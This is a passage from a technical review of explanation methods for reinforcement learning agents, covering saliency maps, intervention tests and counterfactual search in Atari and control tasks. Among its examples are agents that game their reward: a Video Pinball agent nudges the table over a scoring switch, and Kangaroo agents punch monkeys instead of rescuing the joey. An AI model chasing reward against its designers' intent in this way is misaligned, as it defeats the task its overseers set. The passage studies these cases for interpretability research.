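Beylier and colleagues say that the saliency profiles differed even at matched performance, but their DQN agents scored only half as much in Breakout as the others. DQN's brick saliency also rose just as its score stopped improving. Comparing DQN with PPO alone therefore couldn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the quality of play. However, the QR-DQN agents scored about as much as the A2C and PPO agents and still had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks. Low scores therefore can't explain the difference between the two families, though they may explain some of the difference between DQN and QR-DQN.

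PPO's lower discount factor is less likely to explain the difference in brick share, because A2C used the same discount factor as DQN and QR-DQN but had the same low brick share as PPO. The discount factor might still account for smaller differences between A2C and PPO.

Besides using quantiles, QR-DQN also differed from DQN in its training settings. The DQN agents had twice the learning rate and half the batch size. Both algorithms calculate their training targets with an older copy of the network, which DQN refreshed every 1,000 steps and QR-DQN every 10,000. DQN also reduced its random exploration over a longer part of training. If their profiles differ, any of these settings could be the cause.

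Using frames only from A2C agents remains a concern outside Breakout. Beylier and colleagues tested sets of 5 to 200 frames. The shares changed, but the overall pattern held even with small sets, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the results. However, a larger set of A2C frames would have the same bias.

A harder problem is that LRP explains the network's output, and a DQN agent's output includes a prediction of total future reward, which in Breakout depends on how many bricks are left. An actor's output doesn't have to include this prediction. DQN agents could therefore have more brick saliency just because their outputs predict reward as well as determine the action.

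The blur and gradient checks suggest that this explanation is incomplete. They measured effects on the whole last hidden layer, which the actor and critic share, so the saliency should have included any information about the bricks that the critic needed. DQN and QR-DQN agents still had more saliency on the bricks. The recolouring result also concerns the agents' play rather than their predictions. However, prediction and choosing moves may be hard to separate in a DQN agent, since an error in the predicted total can affect how the agent ranks moves.

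None of the four saliency methods was model-agnostic as Beylier and colleagues applied them, because each needed either the weights or the hidden layer. The recolouring test is model-agnostic, because it requires only altering the game and recording the scores. A model-agnostic replication would mask the bricks and measure how each agent's behaviour changes, to test whether the gap of 40 points remains when saliency is measured only from behaviour.

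### Earlier work on DQN in Breakout

The late rise in DQN's brick saliency has a precedent. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to follow DQN agents through six training runs on Breakout. They divided the average relevance of an object's pixels by the average relevance of all pixels in the frame, which corrects for the object's size in a way that its share of the total relevance doesn't. Bricks that covered 10% of the frame and had 60% of the relevance would score 6, while a ball that covered 0.1% and had 5% would score 50.

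Relevance was highest on the ball at first, then rose on the paddle, and finally in the corners of the playing field, where the agent had learned to dig tunnels through the wall. The late rise that Beylier and colleagues found in DQN and QR-DQN agents may reflect the same strategy. But tunnelling can't be what separates the two families, because the actor-critic (A3C) agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied also dug tunnels.

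Lapuschkin and colleagues also showed how much a DQN agent's map changes within one game. Early on, almost all the relevance was on the ball, though it rose briefly on the paddle when the ball came down. Once the ball sped up, the tunnel area also became relevant. After the agent finished the tunnel, relevance stayed above the wall even while the ball was below it. A brick share averaged over 50 frames therefore depends on how many frames come from each stage, which is another reason to collect frames from whole games.

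The same agents had a weakness that did not show in their scores. If one lost the ball late in a game while its paddle was away from the centre, it often failed to launch the next one. In one recorded case, the agent kept moving right when the paddle was already against the edge of the screen. Because the frame no longer changed, neither did the action-values, and the agent kept choosing the same move. Only its random moves, made 10% of the time, could restart the game. Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed the failure to a lack of training experience with walls that had few bricks left.

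That explanation fits the later recolouring result, since both suggest that a DQN policy can fail when the wall looks unfamiliar. Some of the difference in robustness between algorithms could also come from randomness in how the agents choose moves, rather than from what the networks learned. A DQN agent without random moves repeats its choice while the frame stays the same, whereas an A2C or PPO agent that samples its moves would eventually launch the ball.

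In Video Pinball, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a DQN agent that never used the flippers. Instead, it steered the ball back and forth over a scoring switch by nudging the table gently enough to avoid a penalty. The LRP maps showed no relevance on the flippers throughout the game. All of these agents used DQN, so the study can't show whether agents trained by other algorithms would have learned the same strategy.

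### Saliency, game score and human gaze

In 2020, Guo and colleagues asked whether agents depend on the same parts of the screen as people. They trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame, using eye-tracking data from expert players of six Atari games. The games were slowed down so that the players had time to look around. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with human gaze in recordings it had not trained on.

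Guo and colleagues then compared these predictions with blur maps of PPO agents. The average correlation rose from 0.17 for untrained networks to 0.32 for trained ones, so the two still differed considerably. But during training, similarity to human gaze correlated strongly with the agents' scores (0.81 on average). To check that gaze was a useful reference, they repeated the comparison with a map of motion on the screen and a map of eye-catching colours, edges and brightness. Similarity to the motion map had a correlation of 0.40 with the score, and similarity to the map of eye-catching features had a correlation of −0.26. Learning seems to shift an agent's saliency from eye-catching features towards what matters in the game.

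They extended the analysis to agents that other groups had trained with DQN, A2C, Rainbow, C51 (a relative of QR-DQN that also learns the spread of returns) and two evolutionary algorithms, ES and GA. There were three to five agents per algorithm. Agents with higher scores again tended to have maps closer to human gaze, with an average correlation of 0.63 over five games. They left out Montezuma's Revenge because most of the algorithms scored nothing in it.

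Unequal scores may therefore explain some of the differences between algorithms' maps, as they do between stages of PPO's training. But a correlation of 0.63 corresponds to only about 40% of the variation in score, so other causes are possible. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether algorithms with equal scores have different maps. Their frames also came from a PPO agent, and the blur score suits DQN, Rainbow and C51 agents less well than actor-critic ones. The later profiles of Beylier and colleagues come closer to a comparison at equal scores, because QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents had similar scores in Breakout but different profiles.

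A saliency map that resembles human gaze also doesn't guarantee good play. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before a PPO agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary ones, and in one example the agent's map did not highlight an enemy that a person would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze in the frames before a loss. One Ms. Pac-Man agent had high saliency on an approaching ghost and ran into it anyway. Comparing algorithms only by where their saliency lies would not reveal this kind of failure, because the agent responds to the right object in the wrong way.

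### What the Atari Model Zoo compared

The Atari Model Zoo, which Such and colleagues released in 2018, contains agents trained on 55 games, far more than any of these studies covers, with at least three runs for each algorithm. Two of its seven algorithms learn a policy directly with gradients (A2C and IMPALA), three are value-based (DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X) and two are evolutionary (ES and GA). But Such and colleagues didn't compare perturbation saliency maps, and they mention the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues only as something others could add.

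Such and colleagues' nearest equivalent was a comparison of first-layer weights. The size of the weights attached to each of the four stacked frames roughly indicates how strongly that frame can affect the network. In Ape-X, Rainbow, DQN and A2C agents, the weights were largest for the newest frame. The evolutionary algorithms showed no such preference. One of them, ES, also penalises large weights during training, so Such and colleagues ruled out that penalty as the sole cause of the pattern.

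A large first-layer weight doesn't guarantee high saliency, because later layers can discard the first layer's output. Perturbing one frame of the stack at a time would show whether evolved policies depend more on older frames, without requiring access to the weights.

Such and colleagues also looked for individual units with a recognisable function. In Seaquest, an Ape-X agent had a unit that responded to submarines. They found no comparable unit in ES or GA agents, whose activity seemed more spread out. They inspected only a few agents by eye, so this suggests a difference between the algorithms that still needs to be measured.

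Such and colleagues also added increasing amounts of random noise to the frames and recorded how quickly the scores fell. Agents trained by algorithms that learn a policy directly, including the evolutionary ones, lost a smaller share of their best scores than the value-based agents did. This appears to agree with the later recolouring test. However, the value-based agents started with higher scores. An agent that falls from 1,000 to 600 loses 40% of its score, but it is still a better player than one that loses 20% by falling from 400 to 320. They acknowledged this problem and planned to repeat the test on agents saved at human-level scores. Noise also covers the whole frame, so the test can't link a fall in score to any particular object.

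### Algorithms for continuous control

These comparisons all concern Atari games, in which the agent chooses from a short list of moves. Beylier and colleagues did not compare algorithms in their other experiments, where they used only A2C for modified Pong games and only PPO for simulations of a human arm.

Testing SAC and TD3, two common algorithms for continuous control, would help separate the effects of a replay memory from those of using action-values to choose moves. The Atari results can't fully separate these effects because DQN and QR-DQN combine both features. SAC and TD3 also learn from a replay memory, but they train a separate actor to choose the action. If their agents had profiles like those of PPO agents, the replay memory alone would be an unlikely cause of the differences in Atari. If their profiles changed with the size of the memory, as DQN's did, the memory would be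 the better explanation. The test would require applying the saliency method to the actor's output rather than the critic's, and varying the memory size within each algorithm.

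## Testing explanations of behaviour by changing the environment

The recolouring test showed that DQN policies in Breakout rely on the appearance of the bricks, but it didn't show what they use the bricks for. A saliency map doesn't show this either, because it shows only that altering certain pixels changes an output. Researchers who publish these maps often infer a purpose from them. If the gap in the wall is bright, for example, they may write that the agent has learned to aim at it. The map doesn't show that the agent distinguishes a gap from any other dark patch, or that it sends the ball towards gaps in general. To test those claims, an investigator has to change the game and record what the agent does.

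### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for explanations of agents' behaviour that cited saliency maps as evidence. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Those papers took the salient areas to be the agent's focus in all 46 claims, went on to explain its behaviour in 40, and included an experiment for only three.

Two of the three experiments changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps suggested that an agent had memorised positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, an agent usually cleared a triangular formation of aliens by shooting from the left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, it still shot from the left and failed. The third experiment, in Seaquest, was weaker because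 the researchers did not alter the oxygen level. Images that maximised an agent's action-values often showed low oxygen, even for actions other than surfacing, which is the only sensible move in that situation. The researchers then watched the agent play and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One paper explained that a Seaquest agent shot at a diver because it "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues objected that no observation could contradict this. A testable version would predict that replacing the diver with an enemy in the same place leaves the agent's moves unchanged.

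They proposed a template for such claims:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}.$$

For Breakout, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle so that the ball goes towards the tunnel. The investigator can measure $B$ by watching the agent play, but can't observe $R$ directly. Instead, the investigator has to work out what the agent would do in an altered game if it had learned $R$.

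### Three kinds of intervention

A game keeps a state, such as the positions of the objects and the score, and draws each frame from it. A blur changes the frame after the game has drawn it, which can produce an image that no state of the game would produce. Atrey and colleagues changed the state instead and let the game draw the frame. They used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can set every part of the state. They distinguished three kinds of intervention:

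| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concepts in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding faint noise to a frame |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Moving the player to a new position |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that unintentionally changes something important besides its target. Most saliency methods distort the frame, but removing an object can be a fat-hand intervention. In Breakout, for example, a missing ball signals a new launch.

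Whether a change to the environment preserves the relevant concept depends on the claim being tested. Sliding the wall sideways preserves the concept "there is a tunnel" but changes the concept "there is a tunnel on the left", so it is a fair test of whether an agent aims at tunnels in general, but not of whether it aims at tunnels on the left.

Changing the game's state can also produce frames the agent has never seen. The game can draw a tunnel in any column, but an agent that always digs in the same corner may never have encountered one elsewhere.

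### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In all three experiments, they used agents trained with A2C and made gradient, blur and object-masking saliency maps of the altered games. They first shifted the wall of bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to identify tunnels, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the original pattern.

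The result suggests that the agent doesn't respond to every tunnel in the same way, and that the earlier saliency depended on the tunnel's location as well as its presence. However, the agent may still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them. It may also aim at all tunnels but prefer one move more strongly when the tunnel is on the right, which would make that tunnel more salient.

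The experiment can't rule out these possibilities because it measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball. A direct test of the behaviour would open a tunnel in a different column each time and compare how often the ball entered it with how often the ball reached the same column of an intact wall.

### Altering the score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game similar to Ms. Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its position on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and ran 50 games with each alteration. They recorded the accumulated reward and the saliency of the display over the first 1,000 time steps.

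The agent earned less reward in all four conditions, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score display over time stayed close to the original. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency for each type of map.

| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not reported |
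| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Their main text describes all but one of the object-masking correlations as insignificant, but in their appendix only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant (p = 0.20). Neither version is of much use, because the p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, although the accumulated reward barely changes from one step to the next. The size of the correlations is more informative, and even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Some of that may be an artefact, because after an agent died they set its saliency to zero and stopped its reward from growing, which lowers both together.

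The experiment shows that the amount of saliency on the score doesn't indicate how the agent will respond when the score changes. But the agent did worse whenever the score was wrong, so its policy relies on the score display. This supports part of the original claim, since the saliency maps correctly highlighted the score.

It is still unknown whether the agent uses the score to track where it is on a route, because it would also do worse if unusual scores disturbed its outputs. A better test would display the score from a later stage of the route and check whether the agent makes the moves for that stage.

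### Moving enemies nearer

Enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close to the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. To check this, Atrey and colleagues first recorded the distance and object-masking saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames. They then moved salient enemies closer to or farther from the player and measured the saliency again.

Moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency. The correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and the lowest p-value was 0.47. The summary of the recorded frames reports no correlation, but one enemy was more salient when it was near (−0.275) and another was slightly more salient when it was far away (0.119). The table gives a correlation of −0.298 for a third enemy with a p-value of 0.35, which is impossible with 1,000 frames. The correct correlation is probably −0.030.

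In the blur maps of the recorded frames, all five enemies were more salient when they were near, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship disappeared for four of them. A weak correlation remained for the fifth (−0.126, p = 0.01), which had the largest sample. The pattern in the recorded frames was real, but distance seems to have caused little of it. Enemies might, for example, tend to come close in parts of the maze where the agent's logits are sensitive to any change.

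These results undermine treating saliency as a sign that the agent has detected a nearby enemy. They don't show that the agent fails to avoid enemies, since the experiment did not record whether it changed course. An agent could also survive without reacting to enemies by memorising a safe route, because Amidar is deterministic.

### A shortcut in Pong

A saliency map can highlight all the right objects and still suggest the wrong explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) describes PPO agents in Pong that had learned to use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. This works because the game moves that paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The agents' saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a reader could easily conclude that the agents follow the ball itself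 and watch the paddle to monitor their opponent.

To expose the shortcut, Blüml and colleagues had to separate the two cues. They overwrote values in the emulator's memory so that the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball remains visible and the game gets no harder, so an agent that followed the ball would play as well as before, but agents that use the opponent's paddle do worse. Their toolkit, HackAtari, includes this variation among more than 224 across over 33 games. Most of the variations make the game easier or no harder for people, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score.

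### A mathematical limit on attribution scores

These experiments show that particular maps can mislead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores satisfy the Shapley value's efficiency axiom, with the average output over a set of baseline inputs as the starting point:

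$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\big[f(X)\big].$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $f$ is the model and $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, have both properties.

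A policy with one input shows the problem. Suppose a distance sensor reads 1, the baseline reading is 0, and two policies compute a steering output as follows:

$$f_A(x) = |x - 0.5|, \qquad f_B(x) = \min(x,\, 0.5).$$

Both policies output 0.5 at the present reading. Policy A also outputs 0.5 at the baseline, so by completeness the sensor's score must be 0, even though any small change in the reading changes the steering. Policy B outputs 0 at the baseline, so the sensor's score is 0.5, even though small changes in the reading have no effect. Using the scores to decide which policy responds to small changes would therefore give the wrong answer for both.

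The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of variation that the investigator is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the present input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units, the most common kind, satisfy this if they are large enough. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. Any test that uses only the score therefore satisfies

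$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a model's response to the feature when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting no response when there is none. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so in the worst case the score is no better than guessing.

The scores might be more reliable on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could predict the effect of varying a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was reliably better than guessing on images.

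None of the networks was a reinforcement learning policy, but the assumptions hold for many policies. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, and its network can output any torque or logit. Pixels have a limited number of brightness levels, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values. The proof doesn't apply to a feature that records only whether an object is present, because such a feature has no nearby values. Action probabilities don't strictly fit the second assumption, because they can't exceed 1, but no output in the steering example has to exceed 1.

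The theorem also doesn't cover many of the methods used on agents, though that doesn't make them reliable. Masking one object at a time is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that there is no comparable theory for random masking methods such as RISE. The conditional version of the Shapley value is complete but not linear when features depend on each other, since it can credit an input that the network ignores.

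Policy A's score of 0 correctly indicates that replacing the present reading with the baseline would not change the steering. It is misleading only if the investigator wants to know the effect of small changes in the reading.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. They calculate the cost for the case where the output can never change faster than the input. Suppose the investigator wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by at least 1%. Their formula for a single feature gives

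$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n,$$

which reaches 92% after $n = 5$ runs, with no false alarms. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and ten features need roughly 20,000 runs. This is another reason to test a few named objects rather than thousands of pixels.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features, like the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which roughly means that equally good models can depend on different features. One Pong agent might follow the ball and another the paddle, so an accurate ranking would be different for each. In a comparison of learning algorithms, some differences between seeds may therefore be real differences between policies and not noise in the maps.

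### Saliency as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommended saliency maps as an exploratory tool for suggesting hypotheses that experiments can test. The Amidar maps did this well, since few people would have thought of altering the score display if it hadn't been so bright in them.

Beylier and colleagues accept that a saliency profile alone can't show whether a policy uses a feature. They therefore compare groups of agents on the same frames with the same saliency method, then check any difference against the agents' behaviour.

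In one experiment, Beylier and colleagues used a version of Pong with two balls. Some A2C agents earned rewards only for playing the first ball, while others also earned a reward each time the second ball bounced off their paddle. Saliency was higher on the first ball for the first group and on the second ball for the second group. The researchers then gave 20 trained agents of each kind 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly chose the ball with more saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preference.

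This is better evidence than a map alone, because the saliency agreed with the agents' choices in a separate test. It still doesn't explain how the agents used either ball. The reward could also have produced the saliency and the preference separately, so the experiment shows that the two occur together, not that one explains the other.

Another experiment used a simulated human arm that had to press the button matching a colour on a screen. PPO agents had more saliency on the arm's sense of its own position than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved and the agents could memorise their positions. To test this, Beylier and colleagues trained new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. These agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009), as expected if the original agents had memorised the positions. But they also performed much worse, averaging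 −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill too. Moving the buttons for the original agents, without retraining them, would test more directly whether they had memorised the positions.

### Searching for the smallest change that alters an action

A counterfactual explanation is a situation similar to the present one in which the agent would act differently. For example, an agent driving a car might have braked if there had been another car ahead. A saliency map instead scores every part of the screen. Saulières counts five works on counterfactual states and 32 on saliency maps. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods only in simplified environments like grid worlds and Atari games.

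Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, used a saliency map to guide the search. Their system trains a generative network to redraw the agent's four stacked frames so that the agent chooses a different action, which the user specifies. One term in the training loss penalises changes outside the salient area:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fuse}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \big\rVert_1\Big],$$

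where $s$ is the original input, $s'$ is the new one, and $m$ is the saliency map, with values between 0 and 1. Changing a pixel with a saliency of 0.9 costs a tenth as much as changing one with a saliency of 0. In one highway example, the system added a car in front of a PPO agent, which then moved to the right instead of staying in its lane.

Samadi and colleagues tested DQN, PPO and A2C agents in two driving simulators and three Atari games. The table gives the percentage of generated inputs that produced the requested action.

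| Agent | Highway | Roundabout | Pong | Space Invaders | Ms. Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 100 | 100 | 94 | 46 | 42 |
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 | 57 | 43 |
| A2C | 99 | 60 | 100 | 48 | 39 |

The method worked well on the highway and in Pong. In the other two Atari games, it failed about half the time or more, except with the PPO agent in Space Invaders (43%). No algorithm consistently produced the agents that were easiest to redirect. The changes weren't always small. Outside Space Invaders, the method altered 45% to 61% of the pixels on average, though many of the alterations may have been too faint to notice.

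SAFE-RL isn't model-agnostic, because its saliency method needs the network's weights. It also can't independently check the saliency map, since the map helps determine where SAFE-RL makes changes. If the map wrongly leaves out the score display, SAFE-RL is less likely to reveal that changing the score would alter the action.

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, avoid both problems by searching through the states themselves. The method needs only the agent's chosen action. The user describes each state as a list of variables, such as the position of a taxi and the location of its passenger. The distance between two states is

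$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numbers}} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{categories}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \ne x'_j].$$

Moving the taxi two squares counts as 2, while moving the passenger to any other landmark counts as 1. The search starts from the current state, tries every state one step away, and continues outwards from states in which the agent would take the same action. The connected states with the same action form the robustness region. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. Both are exact, because the method queries the real policy rather than an approximation.

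Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to DQN agents at three stages of training on Taxi, which has 500 states. In one state, the taxi was in the same square as its passenger. The untrained agent drove north into a wall, and its robustness region contained nine largely unrelated states. The half-trained and fully trained agents both picked up the passenger, each with a region of three states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. A good policy should behave this way, because a pickup depends on the positions of the taxi and passenger, not on the destination.

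In another state, the taxi had to drive to a passenger elsewhere. The half-trained agent went the wrong way, and any single change altered its action, so its region contained only the present state. The fully trained agent went the right way, and its region contained 125 states. A large region is therefore not always a sign of a good policy, because a pickup should depend on exact positions, while a general direction of travel should stay the same under many changes.

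The method can also reveal fragile decisions. Elashkin and Grumberg examined two states in MiniGrid, a simple navigation task, where a PPO agent moved forward. The region contained 16 states for the first but only two for the second. In the second, moving the agent up one square made it turn instead.

The exactness depends on discrete states with meaningful variables and on a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. A PPO or A2C agent that samples its actions must first be made to always take the most likely one. Only 404 of Taxi's 500 states are reachable in normal play, so some of the altered states may be impossible, and the off-distribution problem remains.

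The size of the search is a more serious obstacle for Atari. If each of 100 bricks in a Breakout wall is a variable, the wall alone has $2^{100}$ arrangements, far too many for a full search. A shorter version of the algorithm stops at the nearest counterfactuals. With 100 bricks, it checks 100 single changes and, if none of them alters the action, 4,950 pairs. This is feasible, but the number of checks grows quickly if the agent responds only to changes to more bricks at once.

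Elashkin and Grumberg studied DQN in one environment and PPO in another, so their results can't show whether the two algorithms produce different robustness regions. Their method would suit such a comparison because it uses only the chosen action, so logits and action-values don't have to be put on one scale. An investigator could train several agents with each algorithm on Taxi, examine every reachable state, and count how often changing each variable changes the action.

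## Whether saliency differences predict how reliable a policy is

Suppose DQN agents have three times as much saliency on the bricks in Breakout as PPO agents do. The recolouring test supports the conclusion that the PPO policies are more reliable, but only for one object and one kind of change. Concluding that they are more reliable in general requires several further assumptions, each of which holds in some experiments and fails in others.

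### Four meanings of "reliable"

| Meaning | What an investigator measures |
|---|---|
| Stable returns across seeds | How much returns vary among agents trained in the same way |
| Robustness to altered observations | How far the return falls when the frames or sensor readings change but the task doesn't |
| Generalisation to new situations | The return in levels, layouts or against opponents that were absent from training |
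| Avoidance of harmful actions | How often the agent does something its designers want to rule out |

Stability across seeds is a property of a learning algorithm, because a single policy comes from a single training run. The other three apply to individual policies. For generalisation, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, use the generalisation gap

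$$J_{\hat\Theta}(\pi) - J_{\Theta}(\pi),$$

where $J_{\hat\Theta}$ is the average return over the levels used in training and $J_{\Theta}$ is the average over all the levels the agent might meet. A policy that earns 5,000 in its training levels and 1,100 overall has a gap of 3,900.

An agent can be unreliable even when its training is repeatable. Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press buttons in fixed positions, and it scored 76.4 ± 0.25, so its training was extremely repeatable. But they suspected that the agents had memorised the button positions. A small spread across seeds may only mean that every training run found the same shortcut.

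The return also may not measure harm, or even failure at the intended task. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more reward. A saliency map that highlights the monkeys would be consistent with this behavior, but also with fighting past them to reach the joey.

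### From a saliency profile to a prediction

The argument that saliency predicts reliability has four premises:

1. A saliency profile shows which features a policy relies on.
2. A policy that relies on a feature fails when that feature changes.
3. A policy with low saliency on a feature is safe when that feature changes.
4. A profile that matches what a person would watch belongs to a sound policy.

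The first two are enough to predict a particular failure, such as the collapse of DQN agents after the bricks change colour. Calling one algorithm's policies more reliable overall also requires at least one of the others.

### Finding a planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues planted a cue to test whether saliency maps could expose an agent's reliance on it. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, one for each action, and lit the pixel for the move an expert agent was most likely to make. They then trained agents to predict the expert's moves from these frames. They trained control agents the same way, but gave the hint pixels random values.

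After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games: the hints had high saliency only for the agents that had learned from useful hints. This is good evidence that saliency can reveal a dependence that isn't visible in an agent's score or ordinary play.

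The experiment with hint pixels is less direct evidence about reliability, because Greydanus and colleagues report no test in which they removed or scrambled the hints. The agents would probably have played worse without them, but some frames showed high saliency on both the hints and the ball, so the policies may have learned enough about the ball to keep playing. The researchers also knew where to look. Someone examining an unfamiliar agent wouldn't, and the cue may be less conspicuous than a row of pixels with no function in the game.

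### When reliance leads to failure

Song and colleagues studied what happens when a cue like this arises naturally. They use the term observational overfitting for an agent that ties its behaviour to features of the observation that have no bearing on how the environment works. They describe an observation as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $f(s)$ contains the features that mean the same thing in every level, $g_\theta(s)$ contains features specific to level $\theta$, such as its background, and $h$ combines the two into the image the agent receives.

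A simplified version of their linear example shows why the training score can't reveal the problem. Suppose the correct action is $x$, a useful input, and a second input $z$ always equals $x$ in the training level. The policy is

$$a = \alpha x + (1-\alpha) z .$$

Every value of $\alpha$ gives the correct action during training, so a policy with $\alpha = 0.3$ earns the same return as one with $\alpha = 1$. In a new level where $x = 1$ and $z = -1$, the first policy outputs 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 when it should output 1.

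A saliency map can expose this weakness before the agent reaches the new level. If the investigator replaces each input in turn with its value from another moment, the average changes in the output are in the ratio 3 to 7, so $z$ gets 70% of the saliency. With conditional draws instead, both inputs would score zero, as the first knee sensor did in the earlier robot example.

Song and colleagues proved that, in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent can't remove the unwanted dependence on level-specific inputs. In longer simulations, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of these inputs. Adding linear layers to the policy narrowed the gap, even though they don't let a linear policy compute anything new. So two agents trained by the same algorithm can differ in how well they generalise because their networks differ.

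In the same study, agents trained on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, earning reward for moving horizontally through each level, and then played 11 new levels. Blur maps showed high saliency on the displayed timer and score, which change as the agent progresses. An agent that saw only the timer and score still reached a reward of 5,000 in training, so these were enough for it to play the training levels from memory.

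Song and colleagues then trained new agents with a black rectangle over the display. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a larger one, increases of 8% and 11%. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so these gains are probably real. This is a rare case in which a saliency map suggested a change to training that improved generalisation.

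The gains were also small compared with the 5,000 that the agents reached in training. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test started from several positions in each level, but that probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. The maps also showed saliency on clouds and background textures, which scroll past as Sonic advances and could serve the same purpose as the timer.

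Relying on a feature isn't always a flaw. Any good Breakout policy relies on the ball, and its failure when the ball disappears says nothing bad about it. How much a dependence matters depends on how often the feature changes where the agent will be used. If $p_k$ is the probability that a game contains change $k$, $J$ is the normal return and $J_k$ is the return after the change, and no game contains more than one change, then

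$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_k p_k\,(J - J_k).$$

Suppose one agent's score falls from 400 to 20 when the bricks change colour, and another's falls from 400 to 200 when the ball is smaller. If 1% of games have recoloured bricks and 10% have a small ball, the first agent loses 0.01 × 380 = 3.8 points on average and the second loses 0.1 × 200 = 20. The first agent is more reliable here, even though its score falls further when its weakness is exposed. A saliency profile might help an investigator guess which scores $J_k$ will be low, but it contains no information about the frequencies $p_k$.

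### Low saliency does not guarantee safety

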